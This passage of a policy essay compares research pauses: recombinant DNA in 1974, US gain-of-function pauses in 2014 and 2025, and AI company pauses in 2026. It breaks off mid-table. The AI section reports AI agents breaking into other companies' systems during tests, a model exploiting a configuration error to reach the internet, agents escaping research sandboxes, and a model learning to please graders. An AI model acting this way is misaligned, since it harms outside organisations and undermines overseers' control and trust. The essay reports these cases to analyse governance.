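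In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, stopped recombinant DNA experiments that needed the higher levels of containment. It then appointed a board of residents, among them a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil business, who questioned scientists on both sides for months. The board recommended letting the work go ahead under slightly stricter rules than NIH's, and the council agreed in February 1977. A lay body had imposed a pause and, after hearing the evidence, reached nearly the same result as the scientists at Asilomar. Several members of Congress introduced bills to regulate the research in every laboratory, including private ones, but none passed.

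No one has traced an outbreak to recombinant DNA, and NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978. Watson came to regret the moratorium as a needless alarm, but he had the benefit of hindsight. Nobody could have known the risk in 1974, and finding out how to contain it was worth a seven-month delay.

### Ferrets, lost vials and the 2014 pause

Some influenza researchers tried the same approach in 2012. Groups in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, both with NIH money, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. After a public outcry, 39 researchers announced a 60-day halt to such work, which ended up lasting a year. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the halt gave governments time to write rules, and that the United States published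 two new policies on dangerous pathogens in February 2013.

Such experiments are a small part of what the term "gain of function" covers. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) defines it as any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. Such mutations often occur naturally, and many deliberate ones are harmless. The dispute concerns changes that could make a pathogen spread more easily or do more harm. Supporters say the experiments help scientists recognise a dangerous strain before it spreads, while critics say a leak could start the pandemic the work is meant to prevent.

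In the summer of 2014 several accidents strengthened the critics' case. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax, and that one of its laboratories had sent out a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1. Workers on the NIH campus found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s. The accidents showed that even the best government laboratories made mistakes, though none involved gain-of-function experiments. In July a group of scientists including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called for a halt to experiments that could create potential pandemic pathogens.

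On 17 October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza viruses, or the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. Officials asked scientists who already had public or private funding for such work to stop voluntarily. Francis Collins, the director of NIH, defended the research in a statement that The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* reproduced. He said NIH had funded it because it helped to assess which new pathogens could cause a pandemic.

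NIH identified 21 projects affected by the pause and later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. An experiment could fit the wording of the pause without creating anything more dangerous to people. The MERS virus doesn't infect ordinary mice, for example, so researchers who wanted to test treatments had to adapt the virus, the animal or both.

The deliberation that followed was far more open than at Asilomar. The government's biosecurity advisory board held public meetings, the National Academies ran two symposia, and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote a risk assessment of about a thousand pages. In May 2016 the board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. President Barack Obama's science office issued guidance on reviewing such research in January 2017. On 19 December 2017, under Donald Trump, the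 Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a review framework and NIH lifted the pause.

HHS conducted these reviews in private and did not name the reviewers. By early 2022 it had reviewed only three projects.

### Who decides what counts

Officials granted exemptions openly, but they could also rule that the pause did not cover a project. The best-known example involved EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit organisation that used part of an NIH grant to study bat coronaviruses with scientists in Wuhan. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, published by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that is highly critical of such research, describes the case using NIH records. In May 2016 EcoHealth reported that its partners had already built hybrids of SARS-like viruses, and proposed to test how well they infected cells and animals.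 NIH's grant managers referred the proposal to an internal committee, which let it proceed.

NIH required the researchers to stop and report if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. In 2021 it said that EcoHealth had failed to promptly report a result that met this condition, which EcoHealth disputed. The viruses in these experiments were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source, but the case shows how much such a pause depends on officials' judgement. During the nuclear test moratorium, Eisenhower had similarly decided that the very small experiments at Los Alamos did not count as tests.

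### The order of May 2025

The Biden administration wrote a stricter policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May Trump signed an order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), in which he accused Biden of allowing dangerous work with "insufficient levels of oversight". He told the White House science office to revise or replace the Biden policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

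The 2025 order stopped more research than the 2014 pause had. It covered any pathogen or toxin, and it defined dangerous gain-of-function research by a list of outcomes, including drug resistance. Agencies had to end funding for such work in "countries of concern", such as China and Iran, and in countries with inadequate oversight. They had to suspend funding for such work elsewhere until the new policy was ready.

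Within two days, NIH stopped accepting applications for such research and told grant holders to identify work they should halt (*Implementation Update*, 2025). In June it gave them until the end of the month to review their projects and allowed no exceptions.

The most contentious step came in July. Staff at NIH's infectious disease institute listed projects that might meet the definition, then removed those they decided did not. Matthew Memoli, NIH's deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. NIH gave this account and called the staff's assessment inappropriate in a post reprinted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*.

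NIH suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 that concerned tuberculosis. Tuberculosis researchers often work with drug-resistant strains, so the definition covered a field that few people had in mind when they worried about man-made pandemics. In a letter to the White House that Science obtained, Memoli identified another 172 awards for possible suspension. Forty organisations told NIH that the suspensions would make the country more vulnerable to infectious disease, in a letter organised by the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025).

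NIH's judgements narrowed the 2014 pause, whereas one official, Memoli, widened the 2025 pause. He risked less by including a harmless project than by leaving out one the White House considered dangerous. His reading of the order was defensible, since it called for a suspension while a policy was being written and left finer distinctions until later.

### A replacement ten months late

The science office missed its deadline of 2 September 2025. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist at Rutgers University who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. He and other critics of gain-of-function research feared that meaningful restrictions would never come.

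*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared on 20 July, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for research that is meant to achieve, does achieve or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes and could have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include greater transmissibility, a wider range of hosts, resistance to treatment and the re-creation of an extinct pathogen. Research that "could potentially" lead to such an outcome may go ahead once an independent review body confirms that it doesn't meet the definition of banned research.

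Much therefore depends on whether a risk is substantial or only possible. Researchers have to judge this themselves and certify their answer, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the certificates that report no substantial risk. Researchers who certify falsely can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Cautious researchers could declare more of their work or leave the field.

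Lipsitch had given the 2025 order cautious support, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health noted at the time. He said the new policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, which summarises an article in Science. Allen Segal of ASM told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research.

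NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged projects suspended until agencies had published guidance and set up the review body. The body was due by 18 October. NIH gave 17 November as the deadline for guidance, although another passage of the policy allows agencies until January 2027. The law firm Jones Day (2026) mentioned no agency guidance in a summary published on 17 November, and NIH had apparently not issued any. Some of the tuberculosis projects may therefore have been idle for 16 months.

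### What money cannot stop

A government can attach conditions to the research it funds, but a laboratory that doesn't need the money can ignore them. According to a footnote in the 2026 policy, stopping all such research by American organisations would take a new statute. Lathrop GPM's *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain of Function Research* explains that Trump asked in 2025 for a separate strategy on research without federal funding. Fourteen months later, the policy still left the question for an interagency working group to explore.

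Federal funding conditions can affect some privately funded research. A university that takes any federal life-science funding must identify privately funded work of this kind on its campus and report it every year. The policy strongly encourages companies with no federal grants to comply but does not require it, and warns that ignoring the policy may affect their eligibility for future funds. It permits purely computational work, including software that designs new pathogens, unless a listed foreign country or institution is involved.

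American funding rules have even less force abroad. In 2013 a team in Harbin, China, reported making 127 hybrids of H5N1 and a human flu virus, and no American funding rule could have stopped them. Cutting off foreign laboratories keeps American money out of dangerous experiments, but it also removes Washington's main way to influence those laboratories. The growth limit that NIH set for the Wuhan experiments in 2016 may have been poorly enforced, but NIH could set it only because it was funding the work.

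Statutes can reach further within the United States because they can apply to laboratories regardless of who funds them. American law already requires any laboratory that holds certain listed pathogens, such as anthrax, to register with the government. Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH official, told a Senate committee that American oversight was a mixture of laws, regulations, policies and guidelines, and called it arguably the most rigorous in the world. If she is right, a private laboratory elsewhere may face even fewer limits.

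### How the pauses compare

| | 1974 | 2014 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who started it | Eleven biologists, by published letter | The White House, after laboratory accidents and scientists' appeals | The president, by executive order |
| What it covered | Two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment | New federal funding for some work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Federal funding for risky work on any pathogen or toxin |
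| Who complied | Apparently everyone, in several countries | Federally funded projects, of which ten won exemptions | Federally funded projects, with no exemptions at first |
| How it ended | A vote after seven months, then guidelines | A review framework after three years and two months | Still in force for flagged projects in November 2026 |

Berg's group had less authority than the White House but won wider compliance in 1974, including abroad. It also asked for less, since its halt was short and narrow, and scientists who wanted to resume work decided when it ended. The 2014 and 2025 suspensions were to last until officials had finished writing new rules, so each delay prolonged them. Unlike Berg's group, the White House could keep a project stopped for years against the wishes of the scientists running it.

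Congress might have approved the 2025 order if Trump had asked it to vote. A December 2022 law had already barred HHS from funding some pathogen research in countries of concern, and in 2024 a Senate committee approved a bill to create an independent board with power over risky research grants. But Congress had never agreed on a law for private gain-of-function research. The president used his own authority to stop federally funded work quickly, but only a statute could extend the stop to privately funded research.

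It did not bring stability either. The 2026 policy replaced the one from 2024, which had itself replaced rules issued in 2012, 2014 and 2017. The recombinant DNA guidelines outlasted all of them, probably because the early fears faded and NIH could loosen the rules without much opposition. Scientists still disagree about whether experiments that enhance pathogens are worth the risk, so a future president could find support for either keeping or reversing the policy.

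## AI pauses ordered by company heads and governments, 2023–2026

The biologists who asked for a halt in 1974 did the experiments themselves, and their competitors went along until a conference voted to resume work. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a similar halt, lasting six months, on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Its signers included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the businessman Elon Musk. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

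No leading laboratory paused its work in response to the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but this was OpenAI's own schedule, and he complained that the letter lacked technical detail. Musk announced a competing company, xAI, in July. Most of the signers did not run the projects they wanted to stop, which belonged to competing companies. Nobody had the authority over those companies that Britain's Medical Research Council had over its own laboratories in 1974, when it could tell them to comply.

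At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks while it changed its privacy practices. The authority could act without a president's order or a vote in parliament because it was applying an existing law. Its order covered the use of a finished model in one country and did not stop training.

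President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. It did not stop any training. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some power over industry. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which he could do alone because Congress had never made it a statute. His officials kept the AI safety institute that the Commerce Department had set up after the order, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

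In 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, but they had no more power over the companies than the signers of its 2023 letter.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

The companies began to stop parts of their own work in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong. The main cases with known dates were these:

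| Date | Company | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to the practice tasks it trains its models on | About a month |
| After a July break-in | OpenAI | Some training of its most advanced models | Two weeks; until 28 August for one large run |
| August | Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk training | Up to several weeks |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
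| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Start of training for its next model | At least six weeks |

### Anthropic drops its promise

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its 2023 promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. According to Security Careers Help's *Anthropic Abandons Core AI Safety Promise*, an anonymous summary of a TIME report, the company would instead be open about risks and match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. It would delay development only if it both considered itself the leader in AI and believed the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic argued that it could not make commitments of this kind alone.

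Under those conditions, only a company sure of its lead would delay, which is also the weakness of Scott Alexander's "surgical pause". If every developer adopted Anthropic's rule and each suspected that a rival was ahead, none would delay.

Anthropic replaced the guarantee with a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of goals for security, alignment (making a system behave as its developers and society intend) and the prevention of misuse. The guarantee had bound Anthropic only until its leaders rewrote it, much as Biden's order lasted only until Trump took office.

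Yet Anthropic stopped work twice in early 2026, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026. In February, engineers noticed that a model in training was learning to please its graders instead of doing its tasks, so they went back to an earlier version, discarding three days of training. In April, the company froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month because faulty tasks were arriving faster than staff could check them. Reviewers found problems in more than a tenth of the tasks and put those back into use only after they were fixed.

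The same month, Anthropic's security team led a company-wide effort to protect the company's systems, and this work took priority over research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before going back to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

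Anthropic staff stopped work because the company's training was going wrong and its defences were falling behind, not because of the dropped promise or the new policy. Any company might have such reasons, so these pauses are weak evidence that Anthropic would stop for the sake of people outside it. They do show that a company can interrupt its work during a race when it sees a reason to.

### OpenAI stops, restarts and stops again

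In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and shifted resources to safety.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two weeks later, shows how much of the work had continued. The company had stopped "certain frontier training" for two weeks to secure the systems the training ran on, and then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It kept some larger runs for future versions of Astra, its next model, on hold longer. On 28 August it restarted the large run it had paused, but as of 1 September it was still holding back some small experiments.

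OpenAI said in the same post that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, but it did not give the total delay. It released the model publicly on 3 September, six days after the large run restarted. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the model a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, but it was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" on its own cybersecurity risk scale.

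Before the end of the month OpenAI stopped again, and this time it stopped more. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. That puts the start at about 20 September. (The date of 2 September for the incident in NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* does not fit an 11-day pause and is probably a slip.)

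During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents escaped in several ways, and engineers fixed the weaknesses before restarting. The company also barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models, as Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had ended its pause more than three weeks earlier. Eisenhower, by contrast, had promised to give notice before resuming nuclear tests. The start of a training run is harder for outsiders to detect than a large nuclear test, so the public depends on the company to disclose that a pause has ended.

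On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of the new model, because its researchers were concerned about it taking unauthorised actions. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a company holding back a nearly finished product because of how it behaved. OpenAI was training models again three days later, so this was not a general stop.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google check their own records

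After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its own records for anything similar. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during tests that outsiders had set up. By then it had reviewed 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Anthropic then paused the cybersecurity tests that outside partners ran on its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. For several weeks it also paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. By 31 August both sets of tests were running again under new rules, and so was most of the training, though some high-risk training tasks were still awaiting human review.

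Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its Muse models had broken into another company during a test. In mid-September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He suggested, citing the delay, that companies could manage such problems separately and that the industry did not need to slow down together. Google reported on 18 September, only after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it, that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May.

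The companies paused one after another within the same few weeks, but each did so over its own accidents, and none presented its pause as reciprocating a rival's. Information did spread from one company to another. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for incidents it might otherwise have missed, and Anthropic paused because of what it found. This required no agreement between the companies or shared authority.

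### The delay of November

In the last of these decisions, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The decision did not follow an accident. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes his reason as "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The first and largest stage of training will begin in January instead of November, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with the company's progress by then.

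According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones. It is using the pause to move technical staff to safety work and build systems that make its models harder to steal. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* adds that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems.

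Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build later ones. The fear is that AI systems could improve their successors, one after another, faster than people could check the results. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had found earlier that month that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. Amodei recommends that the industry wait 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors.

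The delay goes beyond what Anthropic's February policy requires, because Amodei cited no particular danger and did not claim that the company led the field. But Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presented the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He could therefore end them as easily as he began them.

### How far the chief executives acted alone

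Amodei announced the November delay in an essay on his personal website, and of all these decisions it looks most like an order from one person. He had unusual freedom to make it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can legally weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Eleven days earlier, it had also raised $81 billion in the largest public share sale on record. A shareholder vote would have been the most likely way for a wider group to block the delay, since shareholders had just bought shares in a company that was expected to release better models quickly. Amodei called the delays costly.

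The decisions at OpenAI are harder to trace to one person. *Path to Astra* uses "we" throughout and does not name who ordered the halt. Part of what OpenAI did followed from an existing policy, the Preparedness Framework, which defines levels of danger and requires stronger safeguards for models that reach them. A model counts as "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Once staff concluded that Astra met that definition, the framework left Altman less freedom to release it without further safeguards.

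OpenAI still judges for itself whether a model has reached a level and whether the safeguards are good enough. The two-week pause after the break-in did not come from the framework either. A company that pauses "certain" training also chooses which training to pause.

Safety staff had more influence than the announcements suggest. OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic's security team started the April effort. But a chief executive could have overruled them, as Carter overruled his advisers on the neutron bomb, and outsiders might not have known.

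Outside evaluators could not order a halt, and they mostly affected what the companies disclosed and repaired. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examined the Hugging Face incident for OpenAI, and on 22 October they reported several new weaknesses in its internal systems. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, OpenAI had published METR's review by the end of August, while Anthropic was still planning one of its own. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during its tests.

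These accounts mention customers mainly as people whose work safeguards might interrupt. OpenAI warned its users that the new checks on Astra would sometimes stop legitimate tasks. It also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That gave many companies a reason to want more caution from OpenAI, but there is no evidence that they demanded a pause.

### A petition that the management signed

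On 28 July, a week after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,224 a day later. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, that society might need the option to buy time, and that the tools to slow the whole field did not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

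Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that the employees who signed the open letter wanted the means to slow down if necessary. Unlike the signers of the 2023 letter, they did not ask for an immediate pause. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, still called the employees' letter the most important one in years, partly because so many people inside the companies had signed.

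The petition is limited evidence of what employees thought, because their employers supported it. Amodei and two other Anthropic founders signed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signers were also a small part of the staff of four large companies, so their signatures don't show how all the employees would have voted.

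It does show that the heads of two rival companies wanted someone else to have the power to slow both companies down. The signers said that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic had given a similar reason in February for dropping its promise.

### Stopping in the middle of a race

Both companies slowed down on their own within weeks of that statement. OpenAI stopped its most capable training for 11 days in September while Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI carried on, so competition does not make every unilateral pause impossible. These pauses required neither control of the field nor any authority above the companies.

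The pauses were manageable because they were short and partial. The longest one of known length was the six weeks that Anthropic announced in November, about a quarter of what the signers of 2023 had asked for. Other kinds of training continued during the pauses, as did research and sales, and Anthropic kept releasing updates to its best models through the autumn. Most of the pauses also gave the company something it needed anyway, such as systems its own agents could not escape from. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons also required little sacrifice.

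The pauses also did little to slow the field. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability. One company cannot do that while several others are close behind. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training in August without coordinating, and the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" reached the public days later.

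In August, Anthropic similarly distinguished pacing within a company, which means choosing safety over speed when the two conflict, from pacing across the field, which needs government and industry to act together. It said the world would benefit from having a lawful and verifiable way to pace the whole field "as soon as possible".

### What Amodei asks for

Amodei has called for a slowdown but rejected a pause. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. He proposed that companies accept outside evaluators in their offices, that democratic governments and the industry set the pace together, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. In November he repeated that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and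 undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risks are not fixed odds but depend on the choices of the people who build and govern the technology. Because one careless company could endanger the public, he wants the rules to be compulsory, as they are for aircraft and medicines. Diario TI lists what he thinks a law for the leading companies should contain:

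- Companies would assess the risks when they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, as well as at release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
- Outside evaluators would have access much like an employee's, on the pattern of bank supervision.
- A much more capable model could not help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and an agency could extend the wait.
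- An agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would set capability thresholds that developers could not pass without matching improvements in safety.

At present, training goes ahead unless a chief executive stops it. Under the waiting period, training would pause by default, and an agency would only have to wait. Regulators would also be able to block development, so a company could no longer end its own pause by changing its mind. However, the proposal has a large gap because Amodei did not suggest any values for the thresholds, and the length of any real pause would depend on them.

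Gabriela Ramos's objection to letting companies decide alone applies less to this plan than to Anthropic's voluntary steps. The blogger thezvi thinks the plan asks too little, as he writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei describes his strategy as a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good practices and rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. Thezvi replies that this also means racing to build superintelligence, which pushes others to race too, and that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate".

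This year's events give some support to Amodei's strategy, since outside reviews did spread between the companies, although OpenAI went first. The November delay will be a harder test. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported the same day that OpenAI had echoed the call for guardrails, but agreeing that there should be rules is much easier for a company than delaying its next model.

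### A president as the only guardrail

Trump has taken the opposite view of who should decide, saying in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Later that month he said that the United States was not going to put on the brakes. If one person's judgement is the only safeguard, there is no backup when that person, in Carlsmith's terms, cannot track the risk.

Whether a president can order an AI pause also depends on his legal powers. Nixon and Bush gave up weapons that belonged to the government they headed, whereas private companies train the leading AI models. Biden used the Defense Production Act only to demand information, and no president has tested whether the act would allow him to forbid a training run. A lasting ban on private training would probably need a statute, as would a lasting ban on private research on dangerous pathogens.

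On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, cannot be enforced in court and does not oblige any company to stop developing AI. It may still help if auditors find problems that a company would rather keep to itself.

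Trump was rejecting guardrails in public, but his officials had just held the first dialogue on AI between the U.S. and Chinese governments, Roytburg (2026) reported on 24 September in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. That day Xi Jinping visited the White House and urged that AI stay under human control (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The two leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

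The November meeting in Shenzhen, where Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued their declaration on nuclear risks, produced no written commitment on AI. Trump and Xi discussed AI in their separate talks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China*. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. Neither government has explained which decisions the agreement covers or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Bessent also said the agreement would not stop either country from seeking an advantage.

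On 20 November Trump went further and told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what they would cover or when the two governments would negotiate them. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win. Trump had also declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". A leader can reverse a policy in one sentence at a press conference, but that makes it hard to tell whether the new policy is real. Neither Trump nor Xi has named anything the other could match, whereas Bush and Gorbachev named the weapons they would give up in 1991.

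In Washington, the pressure for a compulsory pause comes from some members of Congress. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, wrote in November that Congress could not wait until 2027 to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Her party will control Congress from January, so it could try to force a halt, as Congress did with nuclear tests in 1992. But Russia and France had already stopped testing by then, whereas the AI companies and China are still training new models.

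## What studies of many leaders and states find

Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons and Amodei's delay of a training run are easy to find because both men announced their decisions. Leaders who had the same freedom but never considered stopping made no such announcement. Famous cases of restraint therefore cannot show how often concentrated authority leads to restraint.

Comparing how often single leaders and divided governments halt technologies requires counting every occasion on which they could have done so, including those on which leaders continued in secret, as the Soviet leadership did with biological weapons after 1972. Suppose single leaders ordered seven of ten known halts and divided governments ordered the other three. If single leaders had 700 opportunities to halt a technology and divided governments had 100, then single leaders did so 1% of the time and divided governments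 3%.

### A list of 160 technologies

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, who worked on AI governance at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, described technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. He has counted about 160 candidate cases, many of which he says need much more investigation. The candidates include Edward Teller's idea for a 10,000-megaton bomb, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and a plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to protect American radio communications.

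Maas gives six kinds of reasons for long delays, and only one is a decision from the top, such as the Japanese shoguns' restriction of firearms for 250 years. Others include bureaucratic infighting and mistakes. For example, English inventors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

The list disproves the claim that people never give up a promising technology. It is much weaker evidence of restraint, because many of the technologies may have been expensive or bad. Maas suggests that early electric cars lost out because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, but the batteries of the time gave electric cars a short range. He attributes the end of Excalibur, an American plan for a missile-killing laser powered by a nuclear explosion, to worries about risk and treaties, but its tests had also fallen short of its promoters' claims.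 The research group AI Impacts has its own list of technologies that people did not pursue, which includes Excalibur among the cases the group has not investigated.

Maas accepts that cost or doubts about feasibility explain some of his cases, but he thinks observers also wrongly assume that weapons dropped by governments would never have worked. He adds that unbuilt technologies get little mention, so any list probably misses many of them. It is plausible both that the list includes cases that were not restraint and that it omits cases that were, so it cannot yield a rate.

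He is also cautious about AI, which mostly lacks two of the features that seem to have helped unilateral restraint in the past: a long development path with nothing to sell along the way, and a single institution that owned the work.

Nuclear weapons provide the best cases for testing whether executive decisions cause technological restraint. States have known since 1945 that these weapons work, so technical doubt doesn't explain why a state that could afford them went without. Researchers have also recorded which states tried to build them and when.

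### Personalist dictators and the bomb

In *Making it Personal*, Way and Weeks (2012) argued that earlier studies, which found democracies and dictatorships about equally likely to seek nuclear weapons, had lumped together very different dictatorships. In a personalist regime, one leader dominates the state, and the army and ruling party can no longer resist him. Way and Weeks identified such regimes with eight questions, for example whether a person needs the leader's favour to reach high office and whether the leader personally controls the security forces. By this measure, Stalin and Mao led personalist regimes, but Khrushchev, whose colleagues removed him in 1964, did not.

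Way and Weeks expected personalist dictators to want nuclear weapons more than other rulers. Such dictators fear invasion, but they also fear their own generals and often keep their armies weak. A bomb deters foreigners, and the scientists who build it are unlikely to stage a coup. Personalist dictators also face fewer people who can object to the cost or to foreign sanctions. Only this last point concerns concentrated authority, and the statistics cannot separate its effect from that of the stronger motive for wanting a bomb.

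The data cover almost every country from 1946 to 2009. Because historians disagree about when some programmes began, Way and Weeks ran every test on two sets of dates, one by Singh and Way and one by Jo and Gartzke. They tried to control only for factors a regime could not have caused, such as how many neighbours a country has, a rough measure of its risk of war. Some versions of the model also include military resources and income.

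| Personalist regimes compared with all others | Singh and Way's dates | Jo and Gartzke's dates |
|---|---|---|
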